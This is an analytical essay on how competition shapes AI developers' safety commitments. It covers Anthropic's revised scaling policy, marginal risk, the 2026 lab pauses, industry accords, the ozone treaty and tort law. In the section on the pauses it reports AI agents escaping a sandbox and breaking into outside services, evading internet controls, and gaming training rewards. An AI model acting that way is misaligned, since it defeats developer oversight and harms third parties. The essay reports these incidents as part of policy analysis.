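In the six-month case, a company with these rules would have to finish testing a highly capable model if its rival was far behind, or if its rival was close and just as careful. But if a close rival was about to release an untested model, none of the three promises would require the company to wait. Competition does the most harm in that situation, which may be common given the short leads that Amodei described. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any situation, but it hasn't promised to.

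The promise to match careful competitors is also easy to escape. It requires evidence about all of them, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there are four competitors and each independently has a 90% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four do is 66%. With nine competitors, it is 39%.

Suppose five developers all adopted this promise. If all of them were careful and could prove it, each would have to stay careful. If none were, the promise wouldn't bind any of them, and all five could race without breaking it. So the promise could help sustain caution across the field, but it couldn't make careless developers change. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face the same two possibilities, all careful or all racing, at moderate levels of danger.

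Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new policy, agrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these promises are limited. He describes them as a way to signal intentions, and says that solving a coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He thinks it is very hard for a company to know what precautions its competitors take, and that a stricter rule could therefore commit Anthropic to a costly pause that nobody thinks is a good idea.

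### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky had pushed for a new policy for about a year. His main objection to the old one was that it seemed to require Anthropic to slow down even if nobody else did. People generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves at the next levels of capability, which Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready in time without a pause that could last for years, or restrictions severe enough to have the same effect. He thought such a slowdown might be right if the rest of the field did the same, but he didn't expect it to.

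Karnofsky also thought the strict thresholds distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one, the company might have to stop work, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities or that the safeguards would be good enough, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

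Competition makes this pressure worse because a developer with rivals loses more by pausing. A strict rule that would work well for a sole developer could therefore discourage a developer with rivals from looking for danger. Nine months after it dropped the implied duty to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. This fits Karnofsky's argument but doesn't prove it, since the company's models had also improved and it had revised the threshold twice.

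Another of Karnofsky's reasons is how the public would interpret a pause. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against the misuse of its models for weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable research, including a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had stopped development during that time, most people would have seen it as a false alarm, and competitors could have raised money and recruited staff more easily. He adds that a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is winning.

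He thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising one before anyone knows what the evidence and the politics will be.

### Is this a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather be careful together than race together, even though each gains by racing. Karnofsky strongly doubts that AI developers are in this situation today. He says some companies that aren't far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

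This reason isn't enough by itself, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also sees a rival's restraint as an opportunity. It matters more whether those companies would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. The invented scores below show the difference, and a higher number means a better outcome for that company.

| Outcome for the company | A company that fears disaster | A rival that prefers to race |
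|---|---|---|
| It races and the other slows down | 4 | 4 |
| Both slow down | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 3 |
| It slows down and the other races | 0 | 0 |

Each company gets a higher score by racing, whatever the other does. The company that fears disaster would still sign an enforceable agreement to slow down, because its score would rise from 1 to 3. Its rival would refuse, because its score would fall from 3 to 2. A company might have the rival's preferences because it thinks the danger is small, or because it expects to overtake the leaders if everyone keeps racing.

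Karnofsky names no companies, so outsiders can't check whether any would refuse. He also writes that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, although the policy he helped write points to a collective action problem. The remedy depends on which description is right. If all developers would prefer a joint slowdown, inspections that let them trust each other could be enough. If some would not, someone has to compel them, pay them or change their minds.

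So the idea of judging AI risk by an ideal field is ambiguous. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a coordinated field requires an agreement they can trust, but no change in their aims. If some rivals prefer to race, it also requires a law that binds them. For every developer to be ideal on its own, those rivals would need different aims or beliefs, which is a much larger change than better testing.

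The industry column in Anthropic's policy seems to rely mainly on compulsion. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. A company that preferred to race couldn't opt out, unless it operated in a country without such rules. Anthropic therefore recommends that governments harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

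### How ten small risks can make a large one

Under the new policy, Anthropic can defend a decision to go ahead by arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It calls this marginal risk analysis.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a terrorist group will try to use AI to make a catastrophic weapon. Ten companies have models that could help, and the group will succeed if it can get past any one model's safeguards. It has a 30% chance of getting past each model's safeguards, independently of the others. These figures are invented.

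If only one company had such a model, the chance of catastrophe would be 10% × 30%, or 3%. That is each company's absolute risk. With all ten models available, the chance is

10% × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 9.72%

If one company withdrew its model, the chance would be

10% × (1 − 0.7⁹) = 9.60%

Each company's marginal risk is therefore only 0.12 percentage points. All ten could truthfully report that figure, but the total would be 1.2 points, which leaves out 8.5 points of the 9.7% risk the world faces.

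These points go missing because each company, in its marginal analysis, assumes the other nine models are already out. If the companies released their models one after another, the first would add 3 points, the second 2.1 and the tenth 0.12, for a total of 9.7 across all ten. Only one company can be tenth, but each counts its own contribution as if it were.

One company's improvement looks as small here as it did with the five developers. If one company cuts the group's chance of getting past its safeguards to 1%, the total risk falls only to 9.60%, but if all ten do, the total falls to 0.96%. The conclusion depends on the word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition. A company acting alone can't avoid the risk from the other nine, but a law that applied to all ten could remove most of it.

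A marginal figure can also leave out a company's effect on its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a new model makes rivals hurry, the company that released it has added more than 0.12 points. He argues that a company can also influence rivals for the better, which he calls a Race to the Top. He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in adopting it.

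Anthropic's policy limits its use of marginal arguments. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must compare its models and precautions with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must both agree before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve the report.

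In the example, these rules would reveal both one company's 3% and its 0.12 points. But a reader would need similar information from the other nine companies to work out the total, and Anthropic's policy doesn't bind them.

### How binding was the old promise?

Anthropic's policy has always had some exception for reckless rivals. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless someone stopped it. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and it would then also urge the American government to act.

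METR, which had developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, recommended this kind of exception in 2023. It wanted any company using the exception to admit openly that its work was no longer safe and that its own systems were part of the danger.

Karnofsky accepts that many people nevertheless thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him this more than a dozen times. They had explicitly encouraged him to hold the company to its thresholds and dismissed people who expected it to change them. The reader regards the new policy as "a meaningful breaking of a promise", even though the text always allowed revisions. He had also told employees that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and says almost all of them rejected this.

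If the old policy already had an exception for careless rivals, one might think that little has changed. But Williams and Freund point out that the starting point is now different. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic has no clear lead, the two approaches compare roughly as follows:

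| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| They take strong precautions | It keeps its strong safeguards | It matches its rivals |
| They don't | It may weaken its safeguards | It follows its company plan |
| It can't tell | It keeps its strong safeguards | It follows its company plan |

The biggest difference is in the last row. Uncertainty about rivals used to be a reason for Anthropic to stay strict, but now it exempts the company from the stronger standard. Karnofsky says companies can seldom be sure about one another's precautions, so the last row may describe the usual situation.

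### GovAI's criticisms

Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a release without adequate safeguards would have drawn public criticism and perhaps action from regulators. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led others to address the collective action problem. They don't expect the same effect from a risk report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends the release.

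They are less worried about this than some other critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Karnofsky goes further and doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. If they are right, the old promise prevented few dangerous releases, and dropping it does little harm. The pauses of summer and autumn 2026 don't show whether this is true, because they came after Anthropic had dropped the promise.

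Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund also worry that some may use the change as an excuse to drop their own promises without adding anything in return. Karnofsky replies that a company with little interest in safety would have abandoned its promise anyway once it became a burden. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' risk reports and put pressure on those with poor ones.

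Their most telling criticism is that Anthropic left out measures that would hardly slow it down. It could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Competition may explain why a company won't promise to stop for years, but it doesn't explain these omissions.

The new policy also relies heavily on Anthropic's own reporting. The company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of the public version of each report. Zinner notes that METR couldn't publicly discuss some material, including forecasts for future models, although Anthropic based its November decision on such expectations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Competition is thus a reason both for weaker promises and for withholding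 evidence that outsiders need to judge them.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Williams and Freund compare the new policy with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise, paused, and fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better for the company to be honest about what it will do.

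They add that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and regulate the pace of frontier development. This proposal is closer to what Anthropic's own argument implies, although the company had dropped its old promise nine months earlier.

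### What other companies say about their rivals

Google DeepMind took a similar position in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. It wrote that some precautions have much less value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them. It recommended those precautions to the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on what other organizations did.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is more like Anthropic's old policy, because it starts with strict safeguards and allows exceptions. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

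The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. In the example with ten companies, if one removed its safeguards entirely, the total risk would rise only from 9.72% to 10%. That company could easily call the increase too small to matter, and so could each of the others. OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the careless developer rules out removing all safeguards. But if every company used the same exception, they could all end up only slightly safer than the least careful one, much as the players in Polborn's model all match the most reckless.

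## Have developers shown that one of them, or all of them, can hold back?

By the summer of 2026, many AI developers thought that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single lab could risk starting one, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Within four months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each stopped or postponed some work without an agreement to do so. So competition doesn't make all restraint impossible, but it may keep restraint too brief or too narrow to remove much risk.

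Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

| Announced or reported | Developer | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | An attack by its own agents and a new model's hacking ability |
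| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier training tasks | Several weeks for most of the training tasks | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
| September | Meta | Release of its Muse agent | Not known | Security |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other work that gave its most capable models access to tools | Until it had more safeguards | An agent that got past internet controls |
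| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinitely | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment |

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while the company was testing how well they could hack. They broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it slowed the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly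 the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

The two-week pause gave OpenAI time to strengthen its sandboxes and monitor more of its training, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and tests continued. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026).

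OpenAI also reported that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests modelled on the July attack, while Astra never did. The pause may have contributed little to this improvement, since OpenAI attributed it to several long-running alignment projects.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse and had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI had announced a wider pause in training its top models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run evaded the company's internet controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot.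 The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed American government websites.

### Anthropic's pauses

Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a role reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

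Anthropic had also paused some work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier tasks it used for reinforcement learning. Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported another. The company had resumed most of the training by the end of August but was still reviewing some tasks.

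The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, but Anthropic's became public only when it was mostly over. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep holding back at moderate levels of danger only if each quickly finds out what the other is doing. A company that pauses in secret gives its rivals no reason to slow down.

Anthropic had already given up some speed in the spring. In February, its staff noticed that a model in training had begun to game its rewards, partly by writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point. In April, the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff could no longer check new ones fast enough. The company found faults in over 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused development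 of most new features.

No public scandal prompted these steps, but they did protect the company's own products, since a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may later cheat customers.

The November delay comes closer to restraint for the sake of safety alone. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that it also postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards.

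Even then, Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. It had also announced two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei made the delay public.

### What restraint cost, and whether rivals gained

OpenAI wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave a figure for only one part, the monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with a fixed amount of computing power would have to cut the monitored work by a sixth to make room, the equivalent of losing two months of it every year. The monitoring could therefore slow OpenAI down more in the long run than the two-week pause.

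Nobody has published figures that show whether rivals gained. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, but the gaps between the leading American companies are shorter. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but less than a quarter of a six-month one. A training delay may also take months to affect products. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in August, so each probably lost less ground to the other than the length of its own pause suggests.

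Competition for staff may even have encouraged OpenAI to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Its head of ethics and head of safety systems had both recently left.

The pauses came under strong commercial pressure, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. They are good evidence that a developer can stop valuable work for weeks after its own systems have failed, but much weaker evidence that it would wait six months to prevent a danger nobody has yet seen. By Amodei's account, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, but a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

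Meta's delay of its Muse agent adds little to this evidence, because we don't know how long the delay lasted or how much Meta lost by it.

### The open letter and Amodei's plan

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which means guarding against a race to the bottom. The 2026 pauses were all examples of pacing within a company, but support for pacing across the field grew over the same months.

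On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

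The signers wanted a way to slow AI down if it ever became necessary, but they didn't commit themselves or their employers to slowing down. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further and asked the labs to agree on a common pace immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They called coordination probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe but, like the signers, could not require the labs to coordinate.

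Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan with three steps:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones

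Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His company's six-week delay is about a ninth of one year, the shorter of those periods.

Anthropic committed only to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would leave the race to develop them largely as it is. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown.

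By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs are not giving evaluators the full access employees have, because the labs have intellectual property to protect. If so, competition is weakening the measure meant to let companies trust one another's restraint.

One of Amodei's later proposals gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would wait under a common rule. He wants the law to set an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. That is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic will experiment with on its own. Competition may not explain the whole gap, since a company may also want to try a short wait first.

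Some critics think even the common rule is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a ban, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

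According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he instead signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

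In practice, each company promised to:

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems
- have an internal team check that the controls work
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this

If every company kept these promises, the field would resemble one in which each developer is ideal on its own, as Zuckerberg prefers. He called the accord a significant positive step. The companies also agreed to meet and set common standards, but not to slow down. When OpenAI paused work with its most capable models that month, the accord would not have required its rivals to do the same.

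The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It doesn't set a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different inspections. Some developers, including every Chinese one, didn't sign it. The signers acknowledged that turning their promises into law might make sense. On 4 October, Trump created a group of senior officials to coordinate federal policy on AI. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

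The United States and China have agreed to even less. Reuters reported that after a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country's companies may build.

Amodei welcomed the hotline. Under his own plan, China would cooperate on safety while the United States continued to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The restrictions give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that a joint slowdown would mainly preserve the American lead.

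### How the ozone treaty brought an industry under common limits

Governments have sometimes limited a whole industry successfully. Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in other products had offset the resulting reduction.

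In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened the limits, and rich countries had to end nearly all production by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

One reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded is that large countries gained from cutting CFCs even if other countries didn't cut theirs. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, or $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI developer that pauses alone can't count on a similar benefit, because a rival's system could still cause the same catastrophe.

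The chemical companies also had something else to sell. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed strict limits for years but came to support an international agreement in 1986. It was developing substitutes, which cost more and would have struggled to compete while CFCs remained legal. AI also has only a few leading developers, so regulators would have few companies to deal with. But slowing research wouldn't give those companies a new product to sell. The closest parallel to DuPont may be a developer with strong safeguards, which would gain an advantage if the law required them of everyone. That could lead some companies to support regulation and their rivals to suspect their motives.

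The ozone treaty gave reluctant countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and richer ones paid into a fund to help them. The United States could use access to advanced chips in a similar way, but it mainly uses it to keep China behind. To follow the treaty's example, it would have to offer chips to countries that accepted limits and inspections.

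Scientists could also check whether countries were complying, because CFCs remain in the air for decades. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. AI training leaves no such trace. An inspector may be able to find a large data centre from outside, but can't tell which model the company is training there or how carefully. Evaluators inside the company could find out if it let them see enough.

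## How does tort law decide whose care counts?

Tort law determines when a person who harms someone else must pay for it. In the United States, the usual rule is negligence, under which the injured person must show that the other side failed to take reasonable care. For a few activities, courts instead apply strict liability, which makes whoever carries out the activity pay for the harm no matter how careful they were.

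Lawyers call these activities abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous in older usage. The standard example is blasting with explosives, which can throw debris onto a neighbour's house even when the crew does everything right. An official comment reprinted in Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* calls the danger of blasting "inherent" for this reason.

To decide whether an activity belongs in this group, a court has to assume that people are careful and ask how much danger is left. This is close to the test for inherent risk, and it raises the same problem of whose care to assume.

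### From utmost care to care by all actors

The American rule grew out of an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner hadn't known about the old workings and wasn't negligent, but still had to pay. By the 1930s nearly half of American states had accepted some version of the rule.

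The American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, then included the rule in its Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that judges often follow but don't have to. The Institute has since rewritten the test twice.

| Version | Danger that counts | Whose care |
|---|---|---|
| First Restatement (1938) | A risk of serious harm that "the utmost care" cannot eliminate | Not stated |
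| Second Restatement, section 520 (1977) | Six factors, including "inability to eliminate the risk by the exercise of reasonable care" | Not stated |
| Third Restatement, section 20 (2010) | A foreseeable and highly significant risk that remains despite reasonable care | "All actors" |

The other five factors in the second version are how likely harm is, how serious it would be, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. The third version keeps only two requirements. The activity must be highly dangerous even when everyone is careful, and it must be uncommon (Simons, 2009, *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*).

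In practice, courts had already made reasonable care the main question. Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* reviewed about 100 decisions from the 35 years before 1999 and found that injured people rarely won under this rule. Judges usually concluded that reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, even though the Second Restatement refers to eliminating the risk.

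The result also depended on how broadly the court described the activity. No amount of care makes a leaking underground fuel tank safe, but a careful company can store fuel in sound tanks. Most courts chose the broader description, storing fuel. Similarly, "releasing an untested AI model" could look dangerous however carefully a company did it, while "developing AI models" includes the option of testing them first.

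### Customers, victims and criminals

The drafters' comments show that "all actors" includes more people than the defendant. A draft from 2000 gives the example of handguns and toxic substances, which can do a lot of harm even if the companies that make them are careful. Buyers could prevent much of this harm by using the products properly. According to the draft, this is largely why courts have not treated selling them as abnormally dangerous. Simons quotes a 2005 draft that applies the same requirement to potential victims, but adds that their care makes little difference to the accident rate in any activity courts have classed as abnormally dangerous.

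These examples concern people who use the product or are present when it does harm, not competitors. A rival affects an accident less directly, by putting pressure on the product's maker. But the words "all actors" are broad enough to include rivals, and they don't require the actors to have an agreement. Of the four idealizations, this test is closest to the one in which every developer is ideal separately, except that it also assumes that customers are careful.

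In *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)*, Geistfeld objected to the test when it was still a draft. The test assumes that everyone takes reasonable care. Under that assumption nobody commits armed robbery, so a court would ignore the danger of criminals with handguns. In 1993, criminals used guns in more than a million murders, assaults, robberies and rapes in the United States. Geistfeld wanted courts to judge the danger by how people actually behave, but he opposed strict liability for handgun makers because he thought the law should give weight to self-defence.

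He also showed that courts may imagine a different world when they decide whether carelessness caused an injury. The simplest method is to imagine that only the defendant was careful and everything else was the same. Suppose a dealer illegally sells a pistol to a man who then shoots someone in a robbery. A careful dealer would have refused, but the man would probably have bought a gun elsewhere. The dealer can therefore argue that its carelessness made no difference.

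The same two arguments could protect a careless AI company. Suppose a criminal uses its poorly guarded model to attack a hospital. The hospital could lose under negligence if the court imagines only that company being careful, because the criminal would use a careless rival's model and the attack would still happen. It could also lose under strict liability, where the court imagines everyone behaving well. No one would then commit the attack, so releasing the model wouldn't count as abnormally dangerous.

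Once a court has decided that an activity is abnormally dangerous, the defendant is liable even if a third party's negligence or recklessness caused the harm, according to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016). The Second Restatement leaves open whether the defendant is liable if the third party acted intentionally.

### The chemical spill near Chicago

In January 1979, a railway tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, sprang a leak in a freight yard near Chicago. The chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid was shipping the liquid. Between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons spilled, according to the trial judge in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (Moran, 1987). State officials ordered the railroad that ran the yard to clean up the spill, which cost it almost $1 million, and the railroad sued American Cyanamid.

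Moran held American Cyanamid strictly liable. ELR's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987) reports that he gave weight to the homes beside the yard and thought the risk of serious harm was great even if a spill was unlikely.

The Seventh Circuit appeals court reversed this decision in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990). Judge Richard Posner reasoned that acrylonitrile doesn't corrode or weaken a tank car, so the leak happened because someone had failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, not because of the nature of the chemical. That might have been the company that leased the car to American Cyanamid, the railroad that brought it to Chicago, American Cyanamid itself, or even the railroad that was suing. He thought that careful maintenance would make the danger of a spill negligible, and that the threat of negligence lawsuits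 was enough to make people take that care.

The court didn't need to know who had been careless, because it reasoned as if everyone who handled the car had been careful. If it had imagined only American Cyanamid being careful, it would have had to count the risk that one of the railroads would miss a fault. Posner was applying the Second Restatement, which doesn't specify whose care matters, and he reached much the same position as the later Third Restatement. Its drafters nevertheless criticized his opinion, partly because it left out ethical arguments for strict liability, according to Simons.

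### A rushed AI release

By Posner's reasoning, an accident in the six-month case would result from the company's carelessness, not from the nature of AI. The injured people would have to sue for negligence. Pressure from the rival wouldn't make the release an abnormally dangerous activity, because if "all actors" took reasonable care, the rival would be testing its own model too.

This assumes that reasonable care includes six months of testing. Under the Third Restatement, courts weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions, as Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* explains. The result can depend heavily on whether that burden includes business lost to a rival. The earlier precaution prevented $50 million of expected harm and had a burden of $10 million, or $55 million with the lost business included. Skipping it is careless if the burden is $10 million but may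 be reasonable if it is $55 million.

If a court accepted the higher figure, the company would escape a finding of negligence, but it would also have conceded that reasonable developers release models with this danger, which would help the injured people argue for strict liability. The company would have trouble arguing both that the market left it no reasonable alternative and that reasonable care makes AI safe.

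A company also can't prove that it was careful just by showing that its competitors take the same risks. In 1928 two tugs lost two coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that could have led them to take shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote for the court that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device, and that courts decide what care requires.

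So reasonable care can require more than the field's current practice. But suitable radios were cheap, and one company had already put them on its tugs. The case strongly supports requiring an AI developer to run a quick safety test that its rivals neglect, but it gives much less support for requiring six months of testing that could make the developer lose its lead.

### Careful driving and the number of miles

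The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 why even perfect enforcement of reasonable care can leave too much danger. The risk from driving depends on both how carefully and how much people drive. In a negligence case, a court can consider whether a driver was speeding but will rarely ask whether the trip was worth making. Someone who drives carefully doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they have no legal reason to drive less. Under strict liability, the driver pays for those accidents too, and may decide that some trips aren't worthwhile.

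For AI, care includes testing and security, while the activity level includes how many developers there are and how many systems they release. Those numbers don't change when every developer takes perfect care. In the example with independent failures, five ideal developers posed a 2.5% risk to the world and nine posed 4.4%, although no court could call any of them negligent.

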